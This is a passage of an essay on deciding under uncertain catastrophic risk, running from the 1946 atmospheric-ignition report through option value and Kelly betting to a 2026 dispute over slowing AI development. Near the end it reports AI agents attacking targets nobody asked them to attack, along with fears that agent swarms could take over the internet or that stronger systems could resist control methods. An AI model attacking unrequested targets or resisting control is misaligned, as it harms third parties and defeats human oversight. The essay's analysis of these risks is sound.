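Physicists had faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would spread the reaction across the planet. Hans Bethe soon judged that this couldn't happen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

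Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. The first test had taken place a year earlier, so the physicists didn't rely on this report when they went ahead. But it is a good example of people looking for a failure instead of remarking that nobody had found one.

They compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the most dangerous value. For example, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, so they assumed that every collision at close range caused a reaction, and that each reaction released the most energy that any possible reaction could. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably thin at the top of the range, above 100 billion degrees, with losses only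 about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching such temperatures would take bombs far bigger than any then planned, with a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the hot electrons would lose still more energy to the light passing through it.

They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The word "likely" was probably deliberate, since it fits the rest of the report. They admitted a remote possibility that the air would burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed. Even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

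Eight years later, the forecast for Castle Bravo was wrong about lithium-7 because it depended on knowing which reactions mattered. LA-602 depended on this much less because it assumed that nearly everything would react. An argument built on pessimistic assumptions can still hold when some of the facts are unknown, but LA-602's assumption would not have protected it from an error in calculating how fast hot air loses energy.

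### How far to correct

Some people object that doubts about an argument should cut both ways, since a flawed report may have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree in general. But if a report claims one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so allowing for mistakes pushes the estimate up. (Alice's 99% chance of an AI catastrophe came down to 90% for the same reason.)

P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the collider argument, the repaired version gave a lower risk than the original. The example above used an invented figure of one in a thousand, so its result of one in a million is invented too. Still, nobody should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and anyone who uses a figure nearly as low needs to explain why disaster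 would be so unlikely even if the report were wrong.

Ord and colleagues also argue that the formula would not forbid everything. No argument could prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way in which it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. The two possibilities then cancel, as they did for the old lady crossing the road. They accept that their own paper may be wrong, and it does contain slips. It calls the Mars Climate Orbiter the "Observer", and attributes the extra energy of Castle Bravo to the decay of lithium-7, which is stable. But even a reader who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

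The correction often changes the estimated risk a great deal without changing the decision. Suppose the reactor company's chemist calculates a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal runaway. The board thinks there is a 5% chance that his argument has a serious flaw, in which case the board would return to its prior of 50%. The overall risk is then about 2.5%, which is 250 times his figure but still well below 10%, so the board should build. The difference between one in a billion and one in a million matters only when the possible loss is enormous.

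Successful operation can also reduce doubt about a safety assessment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly safety assessments were badly wrong. Suppose an assessment "proves" that the chance of an accident on each mission is one in a million, but you are only 90% sure of the proof. In the worst case, an accident is certain if the proof is wrong, so the risk on the first mission is about 10%. Bishop and colleagues point out that one safe mission rules out this worst case. After 1,000 safe missions, the proof may still be wrong, but the system can't plausibly be very dangerous. On the same assumptions, the risk on the next mission is at most about 1 in 25,000. The proof and the record together support a claim that neither could support alone, but building the record this way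 is only reasonable if people could tolerate losing the early missions.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Suppose the company brings its reactor up to full power in four steps. The engineer warns before each of the first three that the reaction may run away, and each time it does not. When she objects to the fourth, the chairman says that she has been wrong three times.

Scott Alexander answers this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor had said only that some dose would be dangerous and that he didn't know which.

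Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI when they say that earlier warnings about smaller systems came to nothing, so the next system must be safe too. He also gives a numerical example from the war in Ukraine. Suppose you think two theories are equally likely. In the first, each new type of Western weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and in the second it has no chance. Three new types are then delivered without a strike. That outcome had a 94% chance under the first theory, so your confidence in that theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

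The reactor example shows how a warning can become less credible overall while the next step becomes more dangerous. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the reactor is safe at every power level and an 80% chance that it will run away at some level. She thinks that level is equally likely to fall in any of the four steps.

| Highest power reached safely | Chance that a dangerous level exists | Chance that the next step reaches it |
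|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |

Each safe step supports the chairman's view, and by the end the engineer should be much less sure that the reactor has a dangerous level at all. But each safe step also rules out one place where that level could have been, so if it does exist, it must be at one of the remaining steps, which makes the last step the riskiest of the four.

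The result depends on her assumptions. If the dangerous level could lie anywhere up to a hundred times full power, the fourth step would add very little risk. Alexander's argument similarly works best for dangers that must arrive eventually, just as every drug is poisonous at some dose. He thinks it would be surprising if AI never became able to do serious harm, and that seems hard to deny. But it doesn't follow that an AI system must eventually escape human control, and a sceptic who doubts that is not making the patient's mistake.

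False alarms do count against people who claimed to be confident. Alexander imagines a woman who announces before each election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. The danger she describes doesn't grow from one election to the next, so she can't use the doctor's excuse. We should lose trust in her slowly if she gives it a 2% chance per term, and very quickly if she gives it 98%. In the Ukrainian example, a theory that predicted a 90% chance of a strike after each delivery would have fallen from 50% to 0.1% after three deliveries without one. Even the modest theory would be down to about 12% after a hundred. So the chairman can reasonably ask the engineer before each step how likely a runaway is. If she says 20% and nothing happens, he has learned little about her judgment. If she says it is practically certain, a single step without a runaway is enough to show that something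 is wrong with her theory.

The chairman should also check what the operators did after each warning. If they fitted a larger cooling pump because the engineer was worried, the safe run that followed is evidence that the reactor works with the larger pump, but not that she was wrong about the old one.

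## When being wrong can be survived, and what waiting costs

The reactor's board has been treating a 10% chance of a fatal fault as the most it can accept. That limit depends on how much the company could gain and lose, so a board that knew just as little about a less dangerous reactor could reasonably decide to build it.

### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that the reactor works, B the benefit if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Building has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, and not building is worth zero. So it pays to build when

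p > L/(B + L).

For the reactor, B is 100 and L is 900, so the chance of success has to be above 90% for building to be worthwhile. At the 50% chance in the original example, the expected value of building is 50 minus 450, a loss of 400 units.

The board could instead order a search, build if it finds nothing, and give up if it finds a fault. Suppose the search has a detection power of 90%. The 50% chance that the reactor is sound adds 50 units to the plan's expected value, and the 5% chance that it has a fault the search misses subtracts 45. In the remaining cases the company gives up and neither gains nor loses, so the plan is worth 5 units before the cost of the search. With a detection power of 99%, missed faults subtract only 4.5 units and the plan is worth 45.5.

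The better search is worth nine times as much, although it finds only a tenth more of the faults. A search with a detection power below 89% is worth nothing, because the board shouldn't build even if the search finds no faults. If the company can repair the faults it finds instead of giving up, the two plans are worth up to 50 and 95 units, less the cost of the repairs.

Now suppose the company builds the same reactor in an empty desert, where a burst vessel would cost only 10 units.

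| Plan | Failure costs 900 | Failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Build without checking | −400 | +45 |
| Search with 90% power, build if clean | +5 | +49.5 |
| Search with 99% power, build if clean | +45.5 | +49.95 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |

In the desert, a 9% chance of success is enough to justify building the reactor. Even the better search adds less than 5 units to the value of building at once, so the board should skip it if it costs more than that. The best decision is now to build the reactor and find out whether it works, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

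### When not knowing is a reason to try

Ignorance can even count in favour of a trial. Suppose a farmer with ten fields hears of a new seed that has a 20% chance of suiting his soil. He would gain 10 units on each field he plants if it does and lose 10 if it doesn't. On a single field, that is an expected loss of 6 units (2 minus 8). But if the seed suits one field, it suits them all, so he can plant one and, if the crop does well, plant the other nine. This gives him a 20% chance of gaining 100 units and an 80% chance of losing 10, an expected gain of 12.

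If he had known that the seed would succeed on one field in five, purely by luck with the weather, he would have learned nothing from planting the first field and should not have planted it. The trial is worthwhile because he doesn't know whether the seed works and can find out without losing much. "You do not know it cannot work" is a fairly good reply to a neighbour who tells him not to plant the first field.

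This was Wildavsky's case for trial and error. SpaceX's Falcon 1, for example, failed three times before reaching orbit on its fourth flight, in September 2008. Each failure destroyed a rocket and nearly ended the company, but the engineers could find out what had gone wrong and fix it.

### Failures that nobody can undo

An *irreversible failure* is one after which nobody can repair the damage and try again. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversibility matters even to somebody who doesn't mind risk. They considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land, knowing that he will later learn more about its value.

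Suppose a dam would bring 100 units if the valley it floods contains nothing valuable and lose 60 if it contains something valuable, and that these are equally likely. Building now is worth 50 minus 30, or 20 units. But a survey could settle the question in a year. If the delay loses 5 units of electricity, a planner who waits has a 50% chance of building a dam worth 95 and otherwise leaves the valley alone, so waiting is worth 47.5 units. The difference of 27.5 is the *option value*, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

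If the planner could cheaply take down the dam and restore the valley, he would have no reason to wait, because he could build now and undo it if the survey turned out badly. Waiting also gains him nothing if nobody carries out the survey, because the region loses a year of electricity without his learning anything.

Economists later pointed out that the argument can favour going ahead when developing is the only way to learn. If the planner had to flood part of the valley to find out how the soil behaves under water, a small dam on a side stream might be worth building even at a loss. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies before the safer operation becomes available.

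### Betting everything

A gamble with good odds can still be a bad one to repeat if each round risks everything. In Scott Alexander's example, you start with $1,000 at a casino and can bet any part of it on a coin toss, which doubles your stake if you guess correctly. You are slightly psychic and guess correctly 75% of the time, so each dollar you bet turns into $1.50 on average.

If you bet everything each time, you will have about $7,600 on average after five tosses, but a 76% chance of having nothing. After 40 tosses the average is about $11 billion, but all of it comes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of having more than a quadrillion dollars, which is more than all the wealth in the world.

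In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a rule for sizing bets. In this game, it means betting half your money each time. You would then have about $187,000 after 40 tosses if you guessed right 30 times, the typical result. Alexander applies this to technology, which he calls a great bet that society should keep making as long as it doesn't stake everything at once. Society recovered from the harm done by thalidomide and leaded petrol. If it tries ten technologies that each have an even chance of going well, it will probably end up far richer if failure means only some accidents. If failure means that everybody dies, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

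Most projects face much better than even odds, but small risks add up. A society that tries 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. This is a serious problem for a policy of letting people try everything.

Readers of Alexander's post objected that Kelly's rule doesn't prove that betting everything is irrational. The rule suits a gambler who values each doubling of his wealth equally. One who values every dollar equally should stake everything, because that gives the highest average winnings. The readers are right, but that gambler has to accept almost certain poverty for a tiny chance of more money than exists. The casino also lets people replay the game, whereas a project that may destroy the world is often a single bet.

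The decision rule covers single bets too, as long as the board counts the whole loss. A society that is destroyed loses what it has and everything it would have gained from later projects. If L is a million and B is 100, the required chance of success is 99.99%. Alexander doesn't conclude that such a bet is always wrong. He thinks the first vaccination had an absurdly small chance of producing a germ that killed everybody, and that a world where nobody ever tried to build AI would be depressing.

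Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, drew a stricter rule from the same idea in a 2014 paper with four co-authors. Taleb and his co-authors would refuse a risk that could spread everywhere and end in ruin unless the builder could show that it was safe, and they applied this rule to genetically modified crops. They thought the harm from nuclear power stations would stay in one place, so they would weigh it against the benefits as usual.

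The choice of genetically modified crops was controversial. A 2016 review by the American National Academies found no good evidence that foods from these crops were worse for health than other foods. Taleb's side could answer that a few decades without a disaster can't rule out a rare one. But conventionally bred plants also spread, and people have carried plants to new continents for centuries, sometimes with terrible results for the local wildlife. To single out modified crops, Taleb and his co-authors need a reason to think that these crops in particular could cause ruin, which is a claim about plants that others can check.

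### The Starship argument

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched an uncrewed Starship, the most powerful rocket anyone had flown. It spun out of control and blew up after about four minutes. The engines also wrecked the launch pad and threw debris and dust a long way, but the accident seems to have hurt nobody.

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose new rocket didn't reach orbit and land safely on its first flight might be great at running a rocket company but was "not qualified to run an AGI company", and that no other human was either. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied, "The risk tradeoff in the two cases is totally different." A rocket company can lose an unmanned prototype, learn from it and build another. Spending years perfecting the first one would probably have wasted money.

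Yudkowsky conceded that he had written the post badly if Graham had misread it. He had meant that a superintelligence has to work the first time because nobody would survive a failure. A species able to build one that worked the first time, he argued, would find rockets so easy that its first Starship would have worked too. He hadn't meant that SpaceX should have been more careful.

A commenter on LessWrong thought this argument was wrong even if making a powerful AI safe is exactly as hard as flying such a rocket correctly the first time. To the commenter, the question is how much more it costs to avoid failure. An extra 10% is manageable, but ten times the cost is a hard political problem. SpaceX showed no sign of trying hard to avoid failure, so its explosion suggests only that success on the first flight would have cost at least a little extra. The commenter added that the argument wrongly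 equates having no second try after a failure with having no chance to experiment beforehand.

When a failed attempt could kill people, engineers can still prepare for it with safer tests. The first space shuttle to reach orbit, in April 1981, carried two astronauts, so NASA couldn't treat it as a disposable prototype. Engineers had already fired its engines on the ground and released a test shuttle from the back of a jumbo jet to see how it glided. These experiments made it possible for the first flight to succeed, but it was still dangerous. NASA later estimated that early shuttle flights had roughly a one in ten chance of killing the crew.

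How much we can learn from a safe trial depends largely on how closely it resembles the real attempt. A trapeze artist can learn from practicing over a net because the net doesn't change how the trapeze swings. But a method that keeps a weak AI system under control may fail on one strong enough to resist it. Testing the method on the weak system can expose flaws, but passing the test doesn't show that the method will work on a stronger system.

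Yudkowsky's position depends on four claims: that somebody will build a first AI capable of wiping out humanity, that making it safe differs importantly from making earlier systems safe, that the attempt will either work or not, and that people won't get another try. His critics mostly dispute the second. If making each system safe is good practice for the next, making the first dangerous one safe is more like the trapeze artist's next performance than his first time on a trapeze.

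People sometimes say that it is unfair to demand success on the first try, since nobody builds anything complicated that way. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy from a science-fiction novel by H. Beam Piper, in which the law can forbid a blind man to drive even though it can't compel him to pass an eye test. This is a good reply to the complaint about fairness, but anyone who demands first-try success still has to show that a single failure of the project would be final.

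### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers have tried to turn such concerns into a general rule, the *precautionary principle*, which has a weak and a strong form. Governments agreed on a weak form at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong form, under which an activity should not go ahead if people don't fully understand its possible harmful effects.

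Under the weak form, the chairman can't refuse to fit a relief valve merely because the engineer hasn't proved that the reaction will run away. But the weak form doesn't determine how large the valve should be, or whether he should build the reactor at all. Under the strong form, he may not build it, because nobody fully understands the effects of a new reactor.

Cass Sunstein, who helped Flyvbjerg test Hirschman's hiding hand, has been the best-known critic of the strong form, though he considers the weak form sensible. He argues that nobody could obey the strong form. Every course of action, including doing nothing, may have harmful effects that nobody fully understands, so the rule would forbid them all. A government that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that delays a drug may leave patients to die of the disease.

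Sunstein thinks people believe the precautionary principle gives guidance because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They can easily picture the dangers of a new machine, but no one is obviously responsible for the harm caused by not having it. The strong form of the principle then seems to support whatever they already preferred.

Defenders of precaution have answered by restricting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself supports something like this for catastrophes, as long as people also count the risks that precautions create. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody has reliable probabilities, the possible gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees matter little, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. He also limited the rule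 to realistic threats, which excludes far-fetched ones such as a pencil destroying the world.

People forget the second condition. If the town is comfortable and the reactor would make it only slightly richer, Gardiner's rule is a strong reason not to build. But the rule no longer applies if people are dying for lack of what the plant would make, because the cautious option then guarantees them very little. The restriction therefore answers Sunstein well when only one option can end in catastrophe, but some people think that with advanced AI, both building it and not building it can.

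### What waiting costs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cited nuclear power, the most common historical example used to warn against too much caution. The activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world. He thinks they made plants so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which worsened climate change. Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power, although some of its decline had other causes, such as the difficulty of financing large plants in deregulated electricity markets.

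After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany ordered its nuclear plants to close early. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from the pollution of coal plants that ran in place of the nuclear ones. These deaths draw less attention than a nuclear accident would, because nobody can identify which people the extra pollution killed.

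A worthwhile check can also stop being worthwhile if it takes too long. Suppose the reactor company would gain 100 units from a sound reactor but loses 5 of them for each year it waits. If the search takes a year, the value of the plan that uses the weaker search falls from 5 units to 2.5, and if it takes two years, that plan is worth nothing. The plan that uses the better search would still be worth 43 units after one year. So a board that wants time for checks should ask what the checks will find and how long they will take.

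Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who doubted Yudkowsky's early optimism in 1998, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

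His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine could raise this to 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. In the decision rule, L is then 40 years and B is 1,360, so launching raises expected lifespan if the chance of success is above about 3%, which means the risk of killing everybody is below about 97%. If the superintelligence could add only 20 years, the same rule would allow a risk of at most 33%.

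The 97% appalled critics, and one said it would justify a bargain that kills most of humanity to prolong the lives of a few. Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to call such a risk acceptable, because the simple model ignores important things, including how people value extra centuries of life. The bigger limitation is that he counts only people already alive. Anyone who thinks it matters whether humanity has descendants has to add them to L, which can push the required chance of success close to 100%. He emphasises in his preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best date, all things considered, depends on factors the paper leaves out.

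Bostrom's models of when to launch are more useful than the 97% figure. On his assumptions, about one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5% of its current value. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. In this case people should launch after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. There is no reason to wait if research makes no progress, or to wait more than a month if it solves the problem in a month. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when progress is moderately slow, and that most delays are under ten years.

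He also suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, because that is when researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A rival may also go ahead if the cautious party holds back. Suppose another company will certainly build beside the same town if the chairman doesn't, and its reactor has a 70% chance of a fatal fault. The expected value of that reactor is 30 minus 630, a loss of 600 units. The chairman's reactor has an expected loss of 400, so he does better to build, provided that this stops the rival. But if each company thinks the other is reckless, both can use this argument, and the town gets a dangerous reactor that neither company would have built alone. They would do better to agree that nobody builds until someone has run the better search, if each can check that the other keeps the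 agreement.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

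He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were then too weak to deceive anyone much, and studying the dangers of AI with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see what goes wrong in the models, so he argues that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

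This is an argument about option value, since time is valuable when it brings information. It also partly supports Wildavsky, because researchers built the models they are learning from. Amodei wants to give safety work time to catch up without stopping training. He proposes independent evaluators inside companies, limits agreed on by companies in democracies, and then negotiations with other countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

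Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. President Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' fears a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips for AI, also thinks the risks are overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspected the companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He said a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

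These are different objections. The point about China is about what could be lost by waiting, and it would matter even if the risks were large. Calling the risks a hoax is a claim that going ahead could do little harm, and it needs evidence like any other claim of safety. Sacks is right that one company can act alone, but it can't make its competitors wait, which is why Amodei wants an agreement. Huang sells chips and Amodei sells AI, so both have a financial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show who is right.

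Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). That could work for a danger that develops slowly enough for a president to notice it and respond, but it would be little use against a failure that is irreversible by the time he hears of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is a fair objection to the decision rule, which takes p as given. For the reactor, each percentage point that better work adds to the chance of success is worth 10 units. But developers may not know which work will improve that chance.

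He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much like the chairman's position, this lets the company go ahead until something persuades it that safety is impossible. The law he proposes is stricter, because it would require outside testing and let the government block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.

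Others think he asks for too little. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government refused and seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

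Lifland also modeled how much delay the proposals would cause. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic had already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Although these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, they suggest that pausing one part of the work can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause.

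Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have an even stricter proposal, a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In Bostrom's model, a permanent ban would make sense only if the initial risk were extremely high and safety research made almost no progress. Such a ban is easier to defend for someone who counts future generations.

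Amodei and Lifland mainly disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by researchers from many countries, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The evidence is now robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it still comes from models, laboratory studies and theory.

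The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the Hugging Face incident. That incident did little damage and gave governments some of the evidence they lacked. If they wait for stronger evidence of the same danger, that evidence may come from an incident that does much more damage.
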